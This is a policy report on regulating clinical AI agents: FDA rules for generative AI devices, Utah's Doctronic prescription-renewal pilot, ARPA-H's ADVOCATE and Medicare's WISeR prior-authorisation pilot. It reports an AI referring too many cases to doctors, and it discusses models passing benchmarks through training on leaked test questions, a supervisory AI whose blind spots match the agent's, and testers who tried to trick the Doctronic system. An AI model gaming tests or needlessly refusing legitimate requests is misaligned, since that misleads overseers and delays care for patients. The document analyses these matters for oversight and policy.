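The maker of a clinical AI agent may need the FDA's permission to sell it, even if the agent has full access to a hospital's records. The agency has authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that contain AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none of them uses generative AI, the technology behind today's chatbots.

### When software is a medical device

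Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. A program that reads blood pressures and sets a new dose can therefore be one.

In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including programs that handle a hospital's billing or scheduling and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without claiming to diagnose or treat anything. The FDA has since loosened its reading of the wellness exclusion. In 2024 the sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to an over-the-counter glucose monitor and said the feature needed no review because it gives only wellness advice.

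The exclusion for decision support is harder to apply. It covers software that makes recommendations to a health professional, but not software that analyses medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to check the reasons for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion to be more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. Arnold & Porter points out that the FDA's discussion of generative AI later that year did not change the policy.

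Renewal software could qualify for the exclusion if it shows a doctor the patient's readings, but not if it renews the prescription itself, because then no professional reviews its reasons. Deciding whether a drug still suits a patient's kidneys is a treatment decision, though the software's maker might call an unchanged renewal clerical work. The FDA can still choose not to enforce the rules, as it has signalled for Utah's trial.

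DataGuidance, a legal research service, describes three main routes by which a device can reach the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of the three. A device of low or moderate risk with nothing similar on the market goes through "de novo" classification. Makers of later, similar products can then avoid much of that work by using premarket notification, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already sold.

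Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, disputes the claim that the agency has cleared no generative AI devices. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be about definitions. The FDA calls a device generative when generative AI is integral to its output or functionality, and Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. If fixed rules determine every medical decision, the FDA could regard the language model as part of the interface. Other developers could copy that design, but such an agent can handle only situations its rules cover.

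### IDx-DR was authorised in 2018 and rarely used

The history of an eye test called IDx-DR suggests that authorisation alone may do little to bring a device into wide use. The test looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye doctor or advises another test in a year. In April 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a specialist interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it caught about 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others.

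Clinics waited almost three years after authorisation for a standard way to bill for this kind of test, which received the only AI billing code in the American Medical Association's 2021 set. Medicare let its regional contractors set the price that year and set a national rate starting in 2022, nearly four years after authorisation.

In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a database of 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found 15,097 for AI retinal tests, including those of IDx-DR's competitors. The database doesn't cover every patient, but even if the true number was ten times higher, there would have been only about 150,000 tests in more than five years, or one for every 200 of the roughly 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes.

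Device review cannot explain why few patients got the test after 2018. The lack of a billing code explains some of the low use, but use was still low two years after the code was introduced. A clinic also has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find an eye doctor for the patients it refers, so a faster review would probably have brought the test to few additional patients.

An agent that only reads and writes records needs no camera, so authorisation could matter more to how widely it is used, though payment could still limit its use. CTA, the consumer technology industry's trade association, told the FDA that without standard ways to evaluate generative AI, clinics struggle to adopt it and insurers struggle to cover it. If that is right, a demanding review that produced trusted evidence could speed up adoption.

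### Where a prescription agent would sit

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It sets no policy and takes no position on whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal guidance could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance only years later.

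The paper's risk grid plots a function's independence against the harm a wrong output could cause. Renewal software could occupy any of the four positions on the independence axis, depending on its design:

| What the software does | Position on the FDA's axis |
|---|---|
| Shows a doctor the readings and kidney tests | Informational, non-directive |
| Recommends a 90-day renewal | Informational, action-directing |
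| Issues the renewal under a professional's supervision | Action-taking, supervised |
| Issues the renewal with no professional involved | Action-taking, fully autonomous |

The agent's position on the other axis depends on the drug and the patient. A wrong renewal of a cholesterol tablet will rarely do serious harm within a month, but a wrong dose of the blood thinner warfarin can cause a fatal bleed. Blood-pressure tablets are probably in between, and higher for a patient whose kidneys are failing. An agent that handles 200 drugs therefore has many positions on the grid. Its maker could ask to start with the safest drugs and add others as evidence accumulates.

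Information can also rank high for consequences. The FDA's examples include advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care and on how to adjust insulin. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive, and a chatbot can shift from general information to instructions over a long conversation. The FDA is also considering a higher ranking for software that patients use themselves, because they are less able to spot a mistake.

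Business groups like the grid but worry about the boundaries between its categories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could describe similar products differently. It also warns that if a small change in description brings much heavier requirements, companies will design products to avoid those requirements rather than to reduce risk. This concern is reasonable, because the exclusion for decision support already has this effect.

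The Chamber also wants the grid to guide how companies manage risk and gather evidence, but not to determine a device's route to market. This would keep the grid from becoming an unofficial classification system, but it would also leave open what developers have to prove about a fully autonomous agent, which is what they most need to know. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't said what evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to existing device classes.

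### Examining software like a doctor

Generative AI accepts almost any question and can give different answers to the same one, so no test can cover every case. Doctors can't be tested on every case either, so they are examined on a sample of what they need to know, supervised early in their practice and rechecked later. The FDA is considering a similar approach, which it calls competency assessment.

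The exam part is benchmarking, in which the developer runs the finished product through large sets of test cases. Testing the underlying language model alone would not be enough, because the developer's instructions, safeguards and user interface can all change how it behaves. The law firm Wilson Sonsini groups the proposed tests under safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, with an extra group for agents. For a renewal agent, a safety test could check whether it refers a patient who reports fainting to a doctor. Proficiency would include adjusting a dose for weak kidneys, and generalisability would include giving the same answer when a patient rephrases a request. A product also scores lower if it refuses too many safe requests.

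Developers could train a language model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model could then pass without having the skill being tested, much as eClinicalWorks' software allegedly passed certification. One remedy the FDA raises is for independent organisations to keep test sets that developers never see. It also expects the experts who judge the answers, whether humans or language models, to be independent of both the device maker and the company that developed the model.

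The second part, clinical confirmation, corresponds to supervised practice. The least demanding option is to run the product on past patients' records. In "shadow deployment", the software runs alongside real care, but the people giving that care don't see its outputs. Other options are to use actors as patients or to have clinicians judge real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. The FDA says it might not require a prospective study for every device.

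Shadow deployment would be a good way to measure how often a renewal agent makes harmful decisions. The agent could decide on thousands of real requests, and researchers could compare its decisions with the doctors'. If 3,000 representative cases produced no harmful decision, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. But shadow deployment would miss the changes in users' behaviour that concern Gans, because doctors who never see the agent's decisions can't come to depend on them. The FDA recognises that it may sometimes be necessary to test the clinician and the software together.

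The choice of comparison could matter as much as the type of study. The FDA asks whether it should sometimes judge a device against the care patients would get without it, including no care at all. An agent that makes slightly more mistakes than a careful doctor might still help a patient who would otherwise go three weeks without tablets, but it would be worse for a patient who can see a doctor tomorrow. A company could make a weak product look good by comparing it with the worst available alternative, so the FDA would need to check who ends up using the product.

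Agents also take many steps, and errors accumulate. If an agent completes each of ten steps correctly 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it finishes the task without an error only about 90 percent of the time. The FDA's suggested tests for agents therefore cover whether they plan within safe limits, notice when a tool has failed, and stop for human approval before doing something irreversible. A pharmacy database, for example, might fail by returning an empty list for a patient who takes six drugs. A renewal agent that interprets the list as "no other medicines" could approve a dangerous combination.

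The agency has not proposed separate rules for agents. It asks whether agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they use outside tools and give people less chance to intervene.

### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The pace of deployment depends most on whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of a product in one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring continues as the product and its users change. Innolitics sells this kind of testing, but its point about changing products is good, because when a company builds on another firm's language model, that model may change without notice.

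The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the original benchmarks on a schedule and after any major change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real decisions. Software could check for drift, such as a growing share of patients unlike those in the original tests. A predetermined change control plan, agreed with the FDA at authorisation, could let the maker update the product within set limits without applying again.

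Whether this protects patients depends on how monitoring works in practice. Suppose an agent renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and makes a harmful mistake in 1 of every 1,000, or 100 mistakes a year. If clinicians review a random 1 percent of renewals, they will see an average of one of these mistakes a year, with a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely would help a great deal. If half of the mistakes involve patients with weak kidneys, who account for 5 percent of renewals, then 1,000 reviews of that group's renewals should find about ten mistakes. But reviewers have to know in advance which groups to sample. Monitoring therefore works better when premarket testing has already found the product's weak points, so one can't fully replace the other.

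The stent study supports the same caution, since European doctors learned almost nothing from everyday use. In the worked example's terms, the FDA would accept a lower q (the chance that testing catches a defect) in the hope of a higher r (the chance that use exposes the defect and the product is withdrawn).

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), an adviser on device regulation, doubts that the FDA will follow through. The agency's guidance already allows data gathered after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but Lenz finds that it has been reluctant to accept such data in practice. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Without them, the FDA could accept weaker evidence at the start and then be unable to require the monitoring expected in return.

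Some of the industry might prefer that outcome. Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposed new universal requirements in an earlier round of comments on monitoring AI devices, arguing that existing quality rules provide robust mechanisms. AdvaMed may be right that one monitoring plan won't suit every device. But if a company gets to market sooner because it promised to monitor its product, the FDA should be able to enforce that promise, for example by making the authorisation expire unless the company delivers the data.

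### Who answers for the agent

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Doctors and hospitals were concerned about who would be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to answer for their products' safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

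That argument is strongest for a fully autonomous agent. A doctor who never sees a renewal can't prevent a mistake in it, whereas the company can test and fix the agent. Responsibility is harder to assign when the hospital has changed the settings, as many did with their medication warnings. A rule that made only developers responsible would give hospitals too little reason to check their own installations.

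The AMA wants the FDA to match its oversight to a product's risk, while protecting patients and supporting "responsible medical device innovation". It takes a firmer position on autonomy, and in June 2026 its delegates adopted policies that treat AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", under physician oversight. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the policies also call for regulations requiring all use of AI in health care to be physician-led.

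These positions are hard to combine. A purely risk-based system could allow an agent to renew prescriptions for low-risk tablets on its own if it performed well enough, but a requirement that a physician approve each decision would prevent this regardless of the evidence. "Physician-led" could also mean that a doctor sets the agent's limits and audits a sample of its work, which would allow some autonomy. The AMA's own billing scheme already has a level for software that starts treatment unless a physician intervenes. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping a person involved in each decision, but they also see the patients whom a faulty agent would harm.

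Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI companies are concentrating on administrative tools and similar uses until the FDA clarifies its requirements, because no one wants "to be the guinea pig". If she is right, uncertainty about those requirements is slowing the development of clinical agents before the FDA has rejected any. The delay does little to improve safety, because it also postpones testing.

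### ADVOCATE: public money for evidence

The government can also pay a developer to be the first to take a clinical AI agent through FDA review. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, runs a programme called ADVOCATE. The programme will spend $62.7 million over four years on AI agents that help manage heart failure and on a supervisory AI that monitors them. Outside evaluators will assess the results, and an FDA submission is due within 24 months of award.

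Heart failure is a demanding choice because patients often take several drugs whose doses need repeated adjustment. Too little of a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, can leave a patient struggling to breathe, while too much can damage the kidneys. An agent that changed these doses on its own would sit near the top right of the FDA's grid. Success with such an agent would be more informative than success with a scheduling assistant, though it might provide little evidence about agents for other diseases.

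The supervisory AI is meant to help because clinicians can't review every decision a widely used agent makes. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent makes 1,000 errors and the supervisor catches 90 percent of them, 100 remain. But if both run on similar language models and share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, the supervisor misses those 500 and 50 of the other 500, so 550 remain. The FDA has asked how to evaluate such a supervisor. One method would be to plant known errors of many kinds among the agent's decisions and count how many the supervisor catches.

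ADVOCATE pays a few developers to find out whether a product works before hospitals depend on it, whereas HITECH paid hospitals to use electronic records. ADVOCATE's budget is about a sixth of 1 percent of the $38.4 billion that HITECH's incentives had cost by 2018. At the estimated $12 million to $48 million for each additional hospital that adopted electronic records, the same money would have paid for one to five adoptions.

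There is a good economic argument for paying at this stage. The first company to take an agent through review pays to discover what the FDA will accept, and its competitors can then follow a clearer path. Companies will therefore invest too little in going first, even when the evidence would be worth far more to patients than it costs. HITECH also wasted money on hospitals that would have bought electronic records anyway. Subsidizing the first company avoids much of that waste, as long as ARPA-H doesn't fund one that was already about to apply.

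The 24-month deadline stops the project from remaining a laboratory exercise, but it could tempt a team to submit a narrow agent that passes easily. The deadline applies to the submission, so the FDA could still ask for more evidence or reject the agent.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot, another federal experiment, exempts selected digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. TEMPO gets products to patients sooner than ADVOCATE would, and it can reveal problems that appear only when people rely on a product. But patients are the first to encounter those problems, so the pilot suits products whose mistakes staff can notice quickly and reverse.

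Even if an ADVOCATE agent wins authorisation, the experience of IDx-DR suggests that hospitals may not use it much. Medicare would need to decide what to pay for an agent's work, and could start during the trials. ARPA-H could also require the teams to publish the failures they find, including those of the supervisory AI, so that other developers can test for the same faults before they apply.

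## State waivers: Utah's test of AI prescription renewals

A state can't waive federal device law, but it decides who may practise medicine within its borders. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The aim is to learn whether the rules should change. The agency that normally enforces a rule must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or cancel it at any time.

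Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The launch announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called Doctronic the first AI "to legally prescribe routine refills". But a doctor approved every refill for at least the first seven months.

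### What the state agreed not to enforce

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed even though it is titled a draft. Under it, the licensing division won't treat the AI's renewals as unlawful conduct, a term that covers practising without a licence. The division also relaxes telehealth rules. It accepts the AI's questions to the patient as a proper medical history, as long as the software follows the agreed steps, and doesn't require the AI to keep a medical record for each patient.

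Under another clause, the division won't discipline a Doctronic doctor for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This clause is hard to reconcile with the office's public statement that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "are untouched".

Patients can still sue, and privacy law still applies. The waiver covers only prescription renewals, so the agreement and its monthly reports leave out Doctronic's chatbot, which had already handled more than 14 million chats when the company applied.

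The contract lists 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing the sedative butalbital. Controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics were never on the list. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that pain management drugs are also excluded, but the list includes ibuprofen and other common painkillers.

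### The path of one request

A patient who has run out of amlodipine, a common blood-pressure tablet, creates an account, learns that she is dealing with an AI, and proves her identity through an outside verification company. She then photographs the bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers.

Next it checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If the records show a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks her why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what else she takes, whether she has had side effects or new illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests she was due.

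If a patient's answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't change the dose or start a new drug. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

### When doctors stop checking first

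The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, after issue |

The software becomes an autonomous agent in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that 10 percent of cases are reviewed in this phase, which would be a much weaker check than the contract requires. Reviewing every case can catch a bad renewal while the patient is still taking the first tablets, but a 10 percent sample would miss nine out of ten bad renewals.

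The state has also changed when phase two begins. The contract set the threshold at 250 patients overall, but it is now 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines. Each group moves to phase two separately, with the office's approval.

In July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement's first term ended in October, but *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) described the pilot on 1 December as operating under an agreement, so the state has presumably extended it.

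### The first five months

Before the launch, the main evidence on Doctronic's AI was a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2 percent of visits, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81 percent. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study was weak evidence about whether the AI could judge whether to renew a long-running prescription.

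Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. TechTarget reports that in the other 9 percent, the first doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In total, the first or second doctor approved 97 percent of the AI's renewal recommendations.

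The AI sent the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, for reasons such as overdue blood tests. Reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of these cases.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and gives no number of cases. Out of every 1,000 requests, the percentages would work out like this:

- The AI recommends 720 renewals and refers 280 patients to a doctor.
- The first doctor approves 655 of the 720 and questions 65.
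- The second doctor approves 43 of those 65, which leaves 22 that neither doctor approved.
- Of the 280 referrals, about 87 were unnecessary.

The precision of the 91 percent agreement rate depends on the number of recommendations, which is missing. With 100 recommendations, 91 percent agreement is compatible with a true rate of 84 to 95 percent, and with 1,000, a rate of 89 to 93 percent.

The 97 percent figure is also biased upward, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. That second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also checked a sample of the 655 approvals, they might have questioned some of them.

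All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needed high agreement to reach phase two. That doesn't make their judgments wrong. In March, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the pilot for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the Medical Licensing Board. The slides also report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

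The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone can't show that the tool is safe to use independently. One reason is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem and the AI doesn't uncover it, the doctor may approve the same bad renewal as the AI, and the case counts as agreement.

The potential consequences of the disagreements are more informative. Doctronic graded the disputed cases as anything from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", and after about three months the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

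Nobody has yet shown that the pilot benefits patients. The office said its only evidence was anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages, because it had left most measures of benefit to later phases. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. But he counted being unable to afford medicine as part of that friction, which faster renewals don't address.

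### What 250 cases can rule out

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find none that would have caused serious harm. The true rate of such renewals could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 cases, it gives 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2 percent. An agent that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year could make up to 1,200 seriously harmful decisions and still have had a reasonable chance of passing. If the true rate were 1 in 500, or 200 harmful decisions a year, the agent would have about a 61 percent chance of a perfect result in 250 cases.

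The first two phases of the original contract cover 1,250 patients. A clean record across all of them would lower the upper limit on the rate to 0.24 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would require a clean record across 30,000 cases.

The new threshold helps. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if the state means those groups, doctors will check 2,250 prescriptions before all nine reach phase two. But the limit within each class is still 1.2 percent, and the classes mix very different drugs. The class for preventing blood clots has five drugs, including aspirin and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding. That class could pass largely on aspirin renewals, with very few for rivaroxaban. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so doctors would check roughly six renewals of each if patients used them equally.

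A threshold based on risk would be safer. Each drug that can kill would have its own, larger number of required checks, and low-risk products such as vitamin D supplements could have fewer than 250.

These limits also hold only if reviewers notice every harmful decision. The absence of reported injuries in phase one provides little evidence about how the AI would perform alone, because a doctor could stop each bad renewal before the patient received it.

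### The Medical Licensing Board objects

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot from the news, its chairman told the Associated Press. The contract had provided for sharing the pilot's results with the board. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction, and that patients who go without this review can stay on an outdated treatment for years. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call in May.

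The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of the state's open-meetings law. The board addressed that complaint at its 21 May meeting, which the AI office's director attended. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), those present ratified the letter unanimously and voted to hold a joint meeting on the pilots.

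The state had the better argument about suspension. Phase one adds a doctor's review to every case and produces the data that both sides want. But the board is worried about what happens when that review ends, and phase one can't settle that. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and an agreement rate can't measure the loss of those check-ups.

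The dispute improved the process. The office and the board now have a joint working group that reviews proposals for new pilots before the office approves them.

### How much of the record should the AI see?

Critics also objected that Doctronic works from dispensing records, without the patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded in a memorandum of 6 May that a full record supports a better decision. The record might show a recent pregnancy, which makes some drugs dangerous, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient taking an antidepressant. It might also show that a doctor has stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy's data.

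The office then asked what information people have when they renew prescriptions today. Doctors covering for a colleague often work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, usually without their earlier medical records. In most states, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. In Utah, that refill can be a 30-day supply or the amount last dispensed.

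The comparison is fair, since a patient turned away by Doctronic may end up with one of these alternatives. But an emergency refill is a stopgap for a patient whose doctor can't be reached, while Doctronic can issue a 90-day supply at a time. The office itself admits that the comparison isn't a complete defence. A pharmacist may know the patient and can see her, and a full record matters most in long-term illness.

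It considered three options:

- **Option A** would allow a renewal only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record, for example through TEFCA, the national exchange, or the patient accepted a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit, and to record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Option C** would change nothing.

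The office chose option B, arguing that option A would shut out too many people. It cited an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That figure overstates the problem, because option A offered those patients a free video visit. Option A would have excluded only those who refused the visit or couldn't manage it, and the memorandum doesn't estimate how many people that is.

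The office's other main argument was that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant. The same memorandum proposes compulsory blood tests for several other drugs on the list. The office also relied on doctors reviewing every case, but that review ends with phase one.

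Option B makes sense while doctors still check every renewal, and the reasons patients give for declining will be useful. The argument for option A becomes much stronger in phase two. The state could keep option B for low-risk drugs and require a record or a video visit for other drugs.

### Liability and the riskier drugs

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that patients had no doctor–patient relationship with it. The terms also capped any claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet the company had bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covered the AI, as Medical Economics reported at the launch. A patient might have had to get the terms overturned in court before that insurance would pay.

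The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance or cover claims themselves. This is a substantial gain for patients, and the state did not need data from the pilot to secure it.

The memorandum also proposed new conditions for drugs that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned.

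| Drugs | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Removed from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel (prevent clots) | Questions about bleeding before each refill, current blood tests on file, a first refill of only 30 days, a doctor's visit around day 90 and a review twice a year |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone (steroids) | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
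| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic) | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

These are the clearest safety improvements of the pilot's first months, and most of them came from doctors and pharmacists reading a list of drugs. The licensing boards could have done that before January, and a few weeks of consultation would probably have led to the same changes. Phase one was still useful because the state could make the changes while a doctor was approving each renewal.

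### From one waiver to a permanent rule

Utah has approved more pilots. Legion Health and August AI also renew prescriptions. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three agreements announced in October "could ultimately see the technology provide care plans and medications without human review". One of these agreements lets Nolla Health's software issue first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

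The acne pilot has stricter terms than Doctronic's original contract. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The software can advance only after agreeing with doctors at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never missing a condition that should have stopped it. A severe injury would return every case to doctors' review. The state needs to specify which kind of agreement it means, because Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate would miss the 95 percent threshold, while its 97 percent rate would meet it.

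The waiver also attracts companies. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that it picked Utah partly for having the "most mature AI sandbox", and the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. Arizona and Texas have similar programmes, so a company that dislikes one state's conditions can try another, which limits how strict Utah can be. So far, though, companies have gone to a state that requires monthly reports and publishes its contracts, so patients are probably better protected than if they had turned to an unsupervised service.

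On 24 November the office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. As Nonalgorithmic explains, the draft would let AI act before a clinician's review only under a sandbox agreement. Review would mean that a clinician judges the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot could run only under such an agreement.

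The draft would also bar the state from waiving malpractice liability. Anyone who controls such a system, including the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable it, could be sued as a health care provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic notes that the wording doesn't rule out hospitals. If it covers them, hospitals would have a reason to avoid being able to shut the system down, although the people closest to the patients should be able to stop a faulty agent quickly. The legislature could avoid this by tying liability to configuring the system or running it badly, rather than to the power to shut it down.

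Under the office's current terms, a sandbox agreement can last at most three years. Even an agent that performed perfectly throughout would then need a doctor's approval again, unless the state had created a permanent route. The office's slides list possible routes, including a licence modelled on a doctor's, with training evaluated by the FDA and a "digital residency" monitored by the state. The draft law keeps autonomous systems in the sandbox, so Utah still has to decide how much evidence would be enough to let one operate outside it.

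## Health AI outside device review: insurers' tools and consumer chatbots

Software in Oklahoma was approving requests for spinal injections without any person reading them, while Doctronic's doctors were still checking every renewal in Utah. The Oklahoma software decides whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, so device law doesn't cover it. Device law mostly doesn't cover general chatbots either, because their makers don't sell them to diagnose or treat anyone.

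### How a request moves through WISeR

Prior authorisation means a doctor needs an insurer's approval before a treatment to be sure the insurer will pay. Private insurers use it widely, but traditional Medicare rarely did until January 2026, when CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. Each state has one technology company that handles the requests. Emergency and inpatient-only care is exempt, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CMMI Model to Test Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2025).

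Humata Health's *A 2026 Roadmap for Collaborative AI* describes the process in Oklahoma, where Humata is the vendor. If a doctor wants to give a 72-year-old patient a steroid injection, for example, the doctor's staff upload the clinical notes to Humata's portal. The software reads the notes, picks the Medicare policy that applies and checks them against its criteria. If they meet the criteria, the software approves the request and writes the letter, on average within four to five minutes.

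If they don't, the request goes to a nurse at Highmark, an insurer that works with Humata. The nurse reads the notes alongside a cover sheet written by the AI and can approve the request. If the nurse doesn't approve it, a medical director makes the final decision. The doctor can argue her case with the medical director or resubmit as often as she likes.

A physician can also treat the patient without first requesting prior authorization. The vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, which can significantly delay the decision, according to Texas Medicine Today's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*.

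The software therefore acts autonomously when it approves a request, but only makes a recommendation when it would refuse one. This division is sensible because a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain, while most wrong approvals only cost money. But the human check on refusals may be weaker than it looks. Humata wants to cut clinicians' time per review by more than half, and its cover sheet points them to the criteria the software found unmet. A nurse who starts from a list of reasons to refuse may overlook reasons to approve. CMS could measure this effect by giving some reviewers the same files without the cover sheet.

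Humata reports that its AI approved 88 percent of the requests that deserved approval. Those approvals would take minutes, and the other 12 percent would wait for a person. The company gives no matching figure for requests the AI approved wrongly.

### Administrative AI moved faster

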